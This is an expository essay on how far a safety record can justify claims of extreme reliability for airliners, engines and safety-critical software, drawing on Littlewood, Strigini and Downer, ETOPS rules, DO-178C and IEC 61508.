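Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, held that their basic message was still valid after two decades. They had meant that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. They rejected other writers' reading that they had set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could justify a claim. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests possible, but a billion simulated hours provide little evidence if the test inputs are unrealistic or the program that checks the answers misses errors.

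If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim. They also argued that considering the probability that software contains no dangerous fault would help, for instance with systems that stay in use for many years. Most of the work on critical software, such as reviews and mathematical proofs, aims to remove faults altogether. This work gives no direct evidence that the failure rate is one in a billion rather than one in a million, but it may give some evidence that the rate is zero.

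Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, let P stand for the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. The chance of operating without failure is then at least P, however long the software runs. If P is 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that no aircraft of the type will ever suffer a catastrophic software failure. In their view, this alone would meet the requirement that engineers do not expect such a failure in the life of the fleet.

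They saw that regulators would not be satisfied, because in the remaining 10% of cases the software might fail on one flight in a hundred. A clean record helps precisely here, since it makes a high failure rate hard to believe. After a past period without failure, the chance of surviving a future period is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)) ÷ (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past)

where q is the chance of failure per flight if there is a fault, and the past and future periods are measured in flights. Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo used whichever value makes the answer worst. A high q would almost certainly have shown itself already and a very low q does little harm, so the worst value lies in between. If P is 50%, a year of clean operation gives at least an 83% chance of another clean year for a fleet of the same size. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would have put it at 50%.

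The argument then depends on whether anyone can justify P. By the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule, a maker would need eight fault-free predecessors out of eight to support a P of 90%, and 98 out of 98 to support 99%. But nobody can confirm that even one predecessor was free of faults, only that it ran for a long time without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo suggested treating such products as having either no fault or a failure rate very close to zero, which weakens the claim slightly and makes it easier to defend. P is still hard to justify, but less so than a direct claim of one in a billion, because P needs to be only moderately high while the direct claim has to be extremely precise.

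### Growing confidence from safe operation

This reasoning suggests a way to introduce a new system without first proving that it is safe for its whole life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed it as an explanation of how software approval for airliners already works. Flight tests cover perhaps a thousand flights, far too few to predict safety over the life of a fleet, but a regulator approving a new type needs confidence only in the first few months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they give confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet, and so on. This explanation was a hypothesis, and they proposed experiments to find out whether the figures support it and whether regulators recognise it.

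*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far ahead a clean record can support confidence in safety. This confidence horizon is a multiple of the clean operation so far. For each horizon, the table shows the prior probability of having no dangerous fault that is needed for 95% confidence of reaching it.

| Horizon, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior probability of no fault |
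|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

An observer with hardly any prior confidence can look only about as far ahead as Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. To look ahead a hundred times the length of the record, an observer must have been almost 95% confident from the start. The record is useful when prior confidence falls between these extremes.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. Suppose the horizon is five times past use. A fleet of constant size that has flown safely for one year can then count on five more. If new aircraft join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the horizon in years is √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already flown. In a similar example, doubling the production rate after five years cut the horizon at that moment from 7.2 to 5.8 years. To limit the risk, a regulator could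 therefore ask a manufacturer to deliver aircraft more slowly at first.

The same researchers later examined how much risk the first passengers run. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagined a regulator who is 99% sure that a new system fails at most once in a billion flights, and who thinks that if this is wrong the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

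0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance of a mistake, so a stricter target on paper would make practically no difference. They name the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which the safety assessment was badly wrong. Their percentages are only illustrative, and they call for research into how often such assessments have failed and by how much.

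Safe operation lowers this bound slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. Because of the remaining 20% doubt, the assessor needs a thousand flights without a failure before the bound falls to one in 10,000.

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer versions of the method that apply confidence gained before a change to the changed system, but some do so only by assuming the change was an improvement.

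### What a large fleet changes

Airlines accumulate far more flights than any test programme could. By 2014, according to Rushby and colleagues, Airbus A320-series aircraft had made over 62 million flights, while a flight-test programme might provide about a thousand. A thousand test flights without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 330 flights. If a particular kind of failure had never occurred in 62 million flights, the bound for it would be one in 21 million.

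Having so many flights also makes the estimated accident rate more precise. The 31 fatal accidents in IATA's 172.5 million flights give a 95% upper bound of one per 4.1 million flights, not far from the observed rate of one per 5.6 million.

A large fleet can also test part of what the approval rules demand. By the rule of three, a type must fly 30 million hours without a catastrophe to show that it meets the limit for all its systems together, which is one catastrophe in ten million flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying nine hours a day, would take about nine years to do this. Showing that a single failure condition meets its one-in-a-billion limit would take three billion such hours. All the jets in Boeing's count have flown just under two billion hours since 1959, so even their combined record could not confirm that limit directly. The fleet would fly its 30 million hours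 with passengers on board, after the regulator had approved the design.

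## Checking that future flights resemble past ones

Thirty million flight hours without a catastrophe support an upper bound on a fleet's risk, but only for flights like those already made. Applying that bound to next year's flights requires stationarity, an unchanging chance of failure per flight. Because some flights are always more dangerous than others, stationarity means that the mixture of easy and difficult flights stays about the same and that no new danger is added.

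A small change in the mixture can matter a good deal. Suppose that 5% of next year's flights take place in conditions ten times as dangerous as before, and the rest are unchanged. The average risk is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

times the old one. If airlines had been averaging six fatal accidents a year, they would now average 8.7. Hardly anyone would notice, because chance alone produces nine or more in about 15% of years when the average is six.

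The mixture changes when a manufacturer alters the design, when people build, maintain or fly the same design differently, or when the world around the aircraft changes. A regulator must approve a new design, so somebody has to examine it, but a factory can lose experienced staff or a war can break out beneath an air route without anyone having to approve the change.

### Downer's argument

Downer has given the fullest account of why the past performance of airliners predicts the performance of new ones. It has four steps:

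1. Tests and models cannot establish that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours.
2. Airliners nevertheless prove to be about that reliable, as regulators predicted.
3. The regulators' knowledge must therefore come from experience in service.
4. A new type has no service experience of its own, so it can borrow that of older types only if it differs very little from them.

The first step rests partly on the fact that the tests would take impossibly long. Downer adds what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers have no complete list of what matters. To test whether an engine can survive a flock of birds, they run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They don't use thawed birds because those have lost moisture, and they still disagree about the right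 species, number and speed. Calculations that treat the failures of two engines as independent have a similar weakness, since one flock can hit both.

Ordinary engineering copes with imperfect tests, but Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that extreme reliability is different, because each tenfold improvement requires engineers to foresee events ten times as rare. Littlewood and Strigini allow one exception, for physical parts that engineers can build to withstand more stress than they will ever meet. A part that survives the greater stress will very probably survive the lesser one. The same reasoning doesn't hold for software, because a program that has handled heavier loads can still fail on an unusual combination of inputs. The first step is therefore more convincing for software and for complicated interactions than for a simple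 metal part.

For the second step, Downer cites a calculation that someone taking one random airline flight a day would have to fly for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about one in 10 million per flight. This figure is good evidence about whole aircraft but not about each system in them. An aircraft type can meet the combined limit for all its catastrophic failure conditions even if one condition is far over its individual limit, as long as the others are far enough under theirs.

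The third and fourth steps explain how regulators could be right without adequate tests. In Downer's account, the FAA looks at how earlier systems performed, satisfies itself that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new system will be about as reliable as the old. Downer argues that this is possible because the industry is reluctant to adopt new designs, materials or principles until others have used them at length, usually in military aircraft, a habit Downer calls "design stability".

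Manufacturers also correct flaws that experience reveals, as when they stopped using rectangular windows after the Comet crashes of the 1950s. Boeing records such lessons in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which guides the planning of new aircraft types. Many of these lessons are very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and would be useless for a radically different design. Predicting reliability requires only a similar predecessor and good data about it, but improving reliability also requires these corrections.

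### Why reactors are different

Downer aims to show that success with airliners gives no reason to trust similar predictions about nuclear reactors. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the nuclear age began, their combined hours would have been about a tenth of the number needed to confirm the reliability that the US regulator requires.

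Reactors also resemble each other much less than airliners do. They work on several different principles, each with its own generations of design, and builders adapt even plants of the same generation to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those designs had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, years without accidents at other plants are irrelevant too.

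Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict extreme reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Even a record too short to confirm such a prediction can refute it. Downer cites one estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, which for 400 reactors means one somewhere in the world every seven or eight years. He concludes that governments should again study what a meltdown would do and prepare for it, instead of dismissing it as too improbable.

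### Concorde's one fatal crash

Concorde is Downer's test case within aviation. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners, and its wings, alloys, landing gear and cruising altitude all differed from theirs. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, at Gonesse near Paris on 25 July 2000. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

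Concorde crashed once in 27 years, but it flew very little. The Independent reports that each British Airways Concorde averaged 2.33 hours a day, compared with 12.7 for one of the airline's long-serving 777s. Downer's total of about 50,000 flights is too low, because British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 for that airline alone, and Air France also flew Concorde. Two accident rates published after the crash imply higher totals. Boeing gave 12.02 "hull losses" per million departures up to the end of 2001, and the AirSafe Journal gave 12.5 fatal events per million flights.

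| Source | Flights by Concorde |
|---|---|
| Downer | About 50,000 |
| British Airways | Just under 50,000, without Air France |
| AirSafe Journal | 80,000 (implied by its rate) |
| Boeing | 83,000 (implied by its rate) |

The higher totals fit the record of the Concorde that crashed, which had made 4,873 flights. If British Airways made 50,000 of 83,000 flights, Air France's seven aircraft averaged about 4,700 each. Downer's figure of 232 million flights for the Boeing 737 over the same period also looks wrong. Boeing's rates imply about 92 million up to 2001 for the first two generations of 737, which had made nearly all of the type's flights by then. Even with both corrections, Concorde had flown very little.

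Concorde's one crash in 83,000 flights is a rate of 12 per million, about seven times the average of 1.72 hull losses per million for all the jets in Boeing's count. But one crash is too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely, and at 95% confidence it is consistent with any rate from 0.3 to 67 per million. If Concorde had been as safe as the average jet since 1959, it would have had about a 13% chance of at least one hull loss in that many flights. At the rate for 737s built from the 1980s onwards, 0.36 per million, the chance would have been 3%. The crash took Concorde's observed rate from zero to the highest of any type in Boeing's count that was still flying.

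Downer's statement that Concorde was ten times less reliable than conventional airliners thus fairly describes what happened, but the count alone does not establish it. The way the crash happened is better evidence. BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d’Oie in Gonesse* (2022), the French investigators' report in the FAA's online edition, traces the crash to a 43-centimetre titanium strip that had fallen from another airliner's engine. The strip cut one of Concorde's tyres during take-off, a fuel tank in the wing ruptured, and the leaking fuel caught fire.

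Concorde's operators already knew that burst tyres could damage the tanks. Tyrepress' *Concorde “Had History Of Tyre Failures”* reported 57 tyre bursts since 1976, or about one in every 1,400 flights, and six earlier cases of tank damage. After a serious case at Washington in 1979, regulators ordered stronger wheels, warnings of low tyre pressure, inspections before every take-off and tyres that could bear twice the normal load. French engineers tested in 1980 whether debris could dangerously pierce the wing, and concluded that its underside needed no protection. A piece of the tank found on the runway in 2000 had given way under pressure from inside rather than from a direct puncture.

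These facts support Downer in part. Experience with ordinary airliners could not have revealed how this wing would respond, and trials did not reveal it either. But Concorde's own service had exposed the weakness two decades earlier, so lack of experience is not the whole explanation. BEA therefore recommended that Concorde's manufacturers, operators and regulators strengthen their analysis of events in service and develop corrections faster.

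### How much a predecessor's success is worth

Littlewood and Strigini were more cautious than Downer about borrowing evidence from older products. Their formula for the chance that a method succeeds again, after n successes in n attempts, comes from assuming that every success probability p is equally plausible at the start. After n successes, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pⁿ, so the expected value of p is

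∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If thirty airliner types in a row had met the safety requirement, the chance for the next would be 31/32, or about 97%. With one failure among the thirty, it would be 30/32, or about 94%. These figures are far from the certainty that a one-in-a-billion claim suggests.

They also assume that the new product belongs with the old ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it differs in some way that matters, and that a product which differs has an even chance of success. After ten successes, the chance of another is then

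0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.83

instead of 0.92. Even an endless run of successes could not raise it above 0.9, because more evidence about the old products does nothing to settle whether the new one is like them.

Nobody knows how to put a number on that doubt for software. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether, and how closely, an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system. Answering them would require a measure of similarity that covered the problem to be solved, the finished program and how it was developed, but no such measure existed.

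A series of small improvements, each followed by long use, can build trust in a product if its parts interact in simple and well-understood ways. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that was not designed to carry it. In some large programs with a long history of repairs, a further repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Whether airliners really change so little

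Airliners have changed a great deal, which is the obvious objection to Downer. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, has a fuselage made largely of carbon-fibre composite, and Assembly Magazine notes that there had been no experience with carbon-fibre bodies. The 787 also used lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA grounded the type in January 2013 after two batteries failed.

Downer answers that manufacturers waited until armed forces had used both composites and fly-by-wire for decades. The history of composites largely supports this. According to FlightGlobal, the Grumman F-14 fighter had a composite tailplane in 1970, and Airbus fitted a carbon-fibre fin to the A310 in 1985 before extending the material to other parts of later airliners. Downer acknowledges that the researchers Slayton and Spinardi found many aviation engineers who considered the move to composites radical, but he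 thinks this only shows how conservative the engineers are. That reply is weak because, by the same reasoning, almost any testimony that a design is new would count as evidence that designs are stable.

Military experience also has limits as evidence. Downer himself describes military aircraft as orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones, so their service could not have shown that fly-by-wire was safe to airline standards. It could reveal common faults, but airlines had to rely on tests, analysis and backup systems for the rarest ones until their own fleets had flown enough. In 2024, the fly-by-wire generation had 0.12 hull losses per million flights, the lowest rate of any generation in Airbus' *Hull Losses*. A substantial change therefore need not make flying more dangerous, but the older aircraft's record could not have shown this in advance.

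*The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (2020) argues from the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative of a long-serving design, that small changes can together significantly affect safety even if none seems significant alone. The MD-11 was also a derivative, which McDonnell Douglas developed from its DC-10. In Boeing's figures to 2001, it had five hull losses in about 1.1 million departures, or 4.59 per million. At the average rate for all jets, the chance of five or more losses in that many departures would have been about one in 25. By that comparison, the evidence that the MD-11 was unusually risky is stronger than the evidence that Concorde was.

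Downer concedes that even a modest change can have serious consequences, but thinks the uncertainty is far easier to manage than with an entirely untried technology. This is plausible, but somebody has to decide which changes are modest. Downer accepts that regulators cannot define a "light modification" perfectly, and much therefore depends on the judgement of manufacturers, who save money if a change counts as light.

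### The same design, built differently

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The NTSB later found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

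The plug's design had a good record. That month, the FAA said the older 737-900ER used the same design and had made 3.9 million flights without trouble from the plug. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of one failure in 1.3 million flights. The bound was reasonable for plugs with their bolts in place, but it could not cover an aircraft that the factory had assembled without them, such as the one in the accident, which was just over two months old.

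One such event does not prove that Boeing's manufacturing had worsened. The accident record has always included some aircraft with manufacturing errors, and stationarity fails only if those errors become more common or more serious. Inspectors reportedly then found badly bolted plugs on other aircraft, which is more worrying because it suggests a fault in how the factory worked. Downer, writing before the investigation was complete, warned against drawing large conclusions from small samples but thought the lapse fitted other signs of decline at Boeing.

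Downer also distinguished it from what he calls rational accidents, which result from facts engineers could not reasonably have known. Everyone knew the bolts were necessary. He argued that if the company was no longer getting such simple things right, it was unlikely to be making the costly decisions whose benefits appear decades later. A good accident record offers little reassurance that the company is still making those decisions, because the record mostly reflects aircraft designed and built under earlier managers.

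### The same aircraft in a different world

Some dangers exist for years before an airliner encounters them. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four engines. The crew could restart them only after descending out of the cloud. The industry had not expected an airliner to lose all its engines at once, and nothing in the 747's record up to then would have given it reason to.

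The danger from interference with satellite navigation has grown even though the aircraft have not changed. GPS signals are very weak when they reach an airliner, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the aircraft calculates a false position or time (spoofing). Armed forces use both against drones and missiles, and airliners flying near the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East regularly encountered this interference between 2024 and 2026. IATA and EASA reported in 2025 that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In April 2024, the Finnish airline Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because landing there depended on GPS.

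Aircraft have other means of navigation, so losing the signal rarely endangers a flight by itself. Spoofing is more troublesome because it can affect several systems at once. Modern terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a false alarm or prevent a necessary one. Crews who hear repeated false alarms may also come to distrust real ones. Much of the long decline in crashes of working aircraft into the ground happened while crews could usually trust the position they were given.

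Any resulting increase in risk would be slow to show up in the world accident rate, because most flights never go near the interference. Estimating the risk on the affected routes requires counting those flights separately, which leaves a much shorter record. Even a million flights through interference without a fatal accident would support an upper bound no lower than one in 330,000, compared with one in 4.1 million for all flights.

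## Using a service record to win formal approval for engines and software

Regulators sometimes accept a service record as formal evidence of safety, although past use is an uncertain guide to future use. They have done so for decades when approving twin-engine airliners to fly far from any airport. Software makers have also tried to win approval with service records, but their records rarely meet the conditions.

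### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the crew must reach an airport using the remaining engine. US airlines therefore need special approval to fly these aircraft more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at one-engine speed in still air. Flights beyond that limit are called "extended operations", or ETOPS.

The FAA has raised the maximum diversion time in steps as experience accumulated. According to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the limit was 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The 2007 rule allowed longer diversions in certain parts of the world. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns fell by more than half.

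The manufacturer must first win approval for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the US design rules, the usual route requires the world fleet of that combination to have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. Two engines running for ten hours add 20 engine-hours. Every month, the manufacturer divides the in-flight shutdowns over the past 12 months by the engine-hours in the same period, counting flights close to airports as well.

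| Longest diversion | Highest permitted rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The minimum record is rather short for this purpose. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours meet the 180-minute limit exactly, but the Poisson calculation gives a 95% upper bound on the shutdown rate of 0.042 per 1,000 engine-hours, about twice the limit. The FAA compares the observed rate, not the upper bound, with the limit.

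The ETOPS approval process makes up for some of the uncertainty in a service record by examining the causes of engine shutdowns. The manufacturer must list every shutdown, the events that led to it and its cause, and generally show that a correction will prevent a repeat. Operators must apply these corrections as a condition of flying ETOPS. However, the manufacturer need not correct a fault if nobody can find its cause, if no remedy is technically feasible, or if the shutdown rate is already low enough.

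The airline needs its own approval. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, it normally had to operate the airframe-engine combination for a year before flying 120-minute ETOPS, and for another year at that level before moving to 180 minutes. Under the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121*, in force in August 2026, an airline must still show that it can achieve and maintain the required engine reliability.

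### From single shutdowns to the loss of both engines

A shutdown is rarely a disaster because the aircraft can fly on one engine. The shutdown rate matters because engineers can use it to estimate the much smaller chance of losing both. Consider an eight-hour flight with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours and a three-hour diversion:

- chance that either engine shuts down: 2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032
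- chance that the other then fails during the diversion: 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006
- chance of both: 0.00032 × 0.00006 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per flight

This is about 2.4 failures per billion flight hours, which is close enough to one in a billion for the FAA to accept in a design calculation. Single shutdowns are much more common, so engineers can estimate their rate from far fewer flight hours than they would need to confirm this figure directly.

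The risk of losing both engines depends on the square of the shutdown rate. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), which proposed the later rule, expressed this as

exposure index = route length × average diversion distance × (shutdown rate)²

For a route of 5,500 nautical miles, an average diversion distance of 800 nautical miles and a rate of 0.02, the index is 1,760. If the rate halves to 0.01, the diversion distance can quadruple without raising the index. The FAA concluded that at 0.01 the risk of two independent failures was too small to restrict diversion time, so it set no stricter rate for longer diversions. The limit on diversion time then depends on other capabilities, such as how long the aircraft can suppress a fire in the cargo hold.

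The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both this way is 0.00032 × 0.001, or about one in 3 million flights. That is 17 times the chance from independent failures. Defense Daily published a similar calculation by the statistical expert Pierre Sprey, who put the increase at 1,668 times, but that figure fits a shared cause in one shutdown in ten, not one in 1,000.

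The FAA agreed that shared causes were a bigger threat than independent failures. Its examples included volcanic ash, running out of fuel, and a mechanic making the same mistake on every engine. Such events are too rare for the shutdown rate to measure well, so the FAA relies on precautions against them, such as not letting one person service both engines at the same time.

In 2018 the FAA found that on Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines, the failure of one engine could make the other more likely to fail. As the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains, some compressor blades vibrated at high thrust and could crack. After a shutdown, the remaining engine might have to run at high thrust for hours, and its blades might already be cracked. The FAA gave airlines three days to put new limits in their flight manuals. According to AINonline's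 *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the maximum diversion time fell from 330 to 140 minutes. Most of the engines' hours had come from flights with both running normally, so their average shutdown rate was a poor guide to how one engine would perform alone on a long diversion.

### What happens if the shutdown rate rises

Manufacturers normally report engine shutdowns and the world fleet's shutdown rate to the FAA every month. They must send operators the instructions needed to keep the rate within the limit. If those instructions are not enough, the FAA can order corrections or withdraw the approval.

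The FAA treats individual airlines more cautiously because one shutdown can sharply raise a small fleet's rate. In its example, 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so they can have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate only 73,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown raises their rate for the year to 0.014. Even if their true rate were 0.01, they would have about a 52% chance of at least one shutdown in a year.

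The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval for a high shutdown rate alone. The airline must investigate, report what it finds and correct any problem. If the FAA finds that the airline's own practices are causing repeated shutdowns, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval.

For a large fleet, the count gives a useful warning that the engine shutdown rate has risen. If the true rate for the 100 aircraft doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the next full year's figure would exceed 0.01 about 98% of the time. Shutdowns suit statistics better than fatal accidents because they are common enough to count and crews usually survive them. Since the fleet's engines share one design, each engine's shutdown is also evidence about the others.

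The count still depends on what qualifies as a shutdown. Defense Daily pointed out that a crew worried about an engine can leave it idling, which keeps the event out of the shutdown rate and may increase the danger. The FAA also excludes a loss of thrust if the crew does not shut the engine down. Manufacturers seeking approval must list failures to achieve the desired thrust separately, so the FAA can see some of the events the rate leaves out.

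Since the Boeing 777, the FAA has also allowed a manufacturer to win approval without a service record for the new aircraft. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the relevant flaws in its earlier aircraft, run extra tests, and fly diversions of the maximum length. It must then track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service. This process resembles Downer's account of how regulators judge new designs by the performance of older ones, but the FAA also checks the new aircraft's own record once it is flying.

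### Product service history in aviation software

Aviation regulators generally judge airborne software by DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US organization RTCA. Most of it concerns how developers should write, review and test the software. An applicant can instead meet some of its objectives with product service history, which is evidence from the software's earlier use. The applicant must show that this use is relevant to the new aircraft, that the developer has controlled changes to the software, and that users reported problems reliably. The regulator also considers the length of service, the errors found and the effect of any modifications.

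A good service history earns credit towards DO-178C's objectives, but it does not give engineers a failure rate they can use in a safety calculation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's explanation that existing methods of predicting software reliability did not give trustworthy results. The paper also describes industry pressure to give more weight to service history, especially for commercial and open-source software not developed to any safety standard. RTCA has asked a committee to write guidance on the subject.

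Daniels and Tudor are sceptical because the chance of failure may change even when the software does not. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. Running a million copies at once would have multiplied the failure-free hours by a million without exposing the fault any sooner.

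### "Proven in use" under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Software is "proven in use" if its operating history is good enough to support using it in a new safety system. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the failure-free hours needed for software that runs continuously.

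| Level | Failure rate must be below | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million |

The standard's table, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, lists 4.6 billion hours for SIL 4 at 99% confidence. That many hours would show a failure rate below one per billion hours, the lower end of the SIL 4 range. Showing that the rate is below the upper end takes only 460 million hours.

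A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nine hours a day would need 140 years to accumulate 460 million hours, but a million computers running continuously would need only 19 days. Makers of popular software can therefore easily collect large totals. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice the number in the table.

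They reject the client's argument because those hours are not independent trials. An operating system's response can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so the whole sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown counts as one trial. That exact sequence will almost certainly never recur. The calculation works better for software that returns to a known state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do.

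The inputs in the new use must also follow the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on this even when the difference seems trivial. For example, some software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. This mode lets technicians inspect the software's internal data, but the software may stop performing its safety function while in it. The supplier's records of normal operation would probably not include that combination of inputs, and the client may not know it exists.

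Suppose the client's new system produces that combination once every 10,000 hours and otherwise behaves exactly as the old one did. The software will then fail about once every 10,000 hours. Someone who ignored this difference would conclude from 100 million hours without a failure, with 99% confidence, that the software fails at most once in about 22 million hours. The actual failure rate would be more than 2,000 times that limit.

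Claiming slightly less confidence when the pattern of use is slightly different would not solve this. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that software contains many decision points where a tiny change in input can produce completely different behaviour.

Software can depend on its environment in ways that even its developer does not know about. Ladkin and Littlewood report that one developer assured assessors its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence.

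The record must also include every failure, even one that another fault has hidden. Having no complaints on file is not enough, because users may not notice a wrong output or may restart the system without reporting it.

Daniels and Tudor go further than Ladkin and Littlewood and reject these statistical models for most software. They prefer disciplined development under DO-178C, supported where feasible by mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements. But their evidence for DO-178C is itself a service record of nearly 30 years in which no investigation attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to meet its requirements. That record is encouraging, but it excludes accidents in which the software met unsafe requirements. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge such accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes, and call requirements the weak link.

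### What makes a record acceptable

| Condition | ETOPS | Product service history (DO-178C) | Proven in use (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | One combination of aircraft and engine, with required corrections | Controlled versions, with changes assessed | Exactly the same version |
| Same use | All flights by that combination, plus tests of long diversions | Earlier use relevant to the new aircraft | Same distribution of inputs and same environment |
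| Complete reporting | Every in-flight shutdown, with its cause where known | Reliable reporting of problems | Detection of every failure |
| Enough use | Normally 250,000 engine-hours | No fixed number of hours | 460 million hours for SIL 4 at 99% confidence |
| Failures allowed | 0.01 to 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Regulator judges the errors found | None in the hours counted |
| After a correction | The count continues | Applicant must show that earlier history still applies | The count normally starts again |

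## Reading incident reports and flight data between accidents

As airlines become safer, they have fewer accidents to learn from, and those accidents have less in common. Few hazards have a measure as convenient as the engine shutdown rate, so airlines and regulators also study precursors, which are harmless or minor events that share causes with serious accidents.

A crash in 1974 showed the danger of sharing information about a precursor within only one airline. TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there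 was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

### Reports from crews and mechanics

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other staff to report any event on a legal list, which includes near collisions and fires, within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. National authorities pass the reports, without names, to a central European database. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Manufacturers must separately report defects in their designs.

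The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary program that began in 1976 in response to the TWA crash. The FAA pays for it but asked NASA to run it because pilots would not have trusted an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter.

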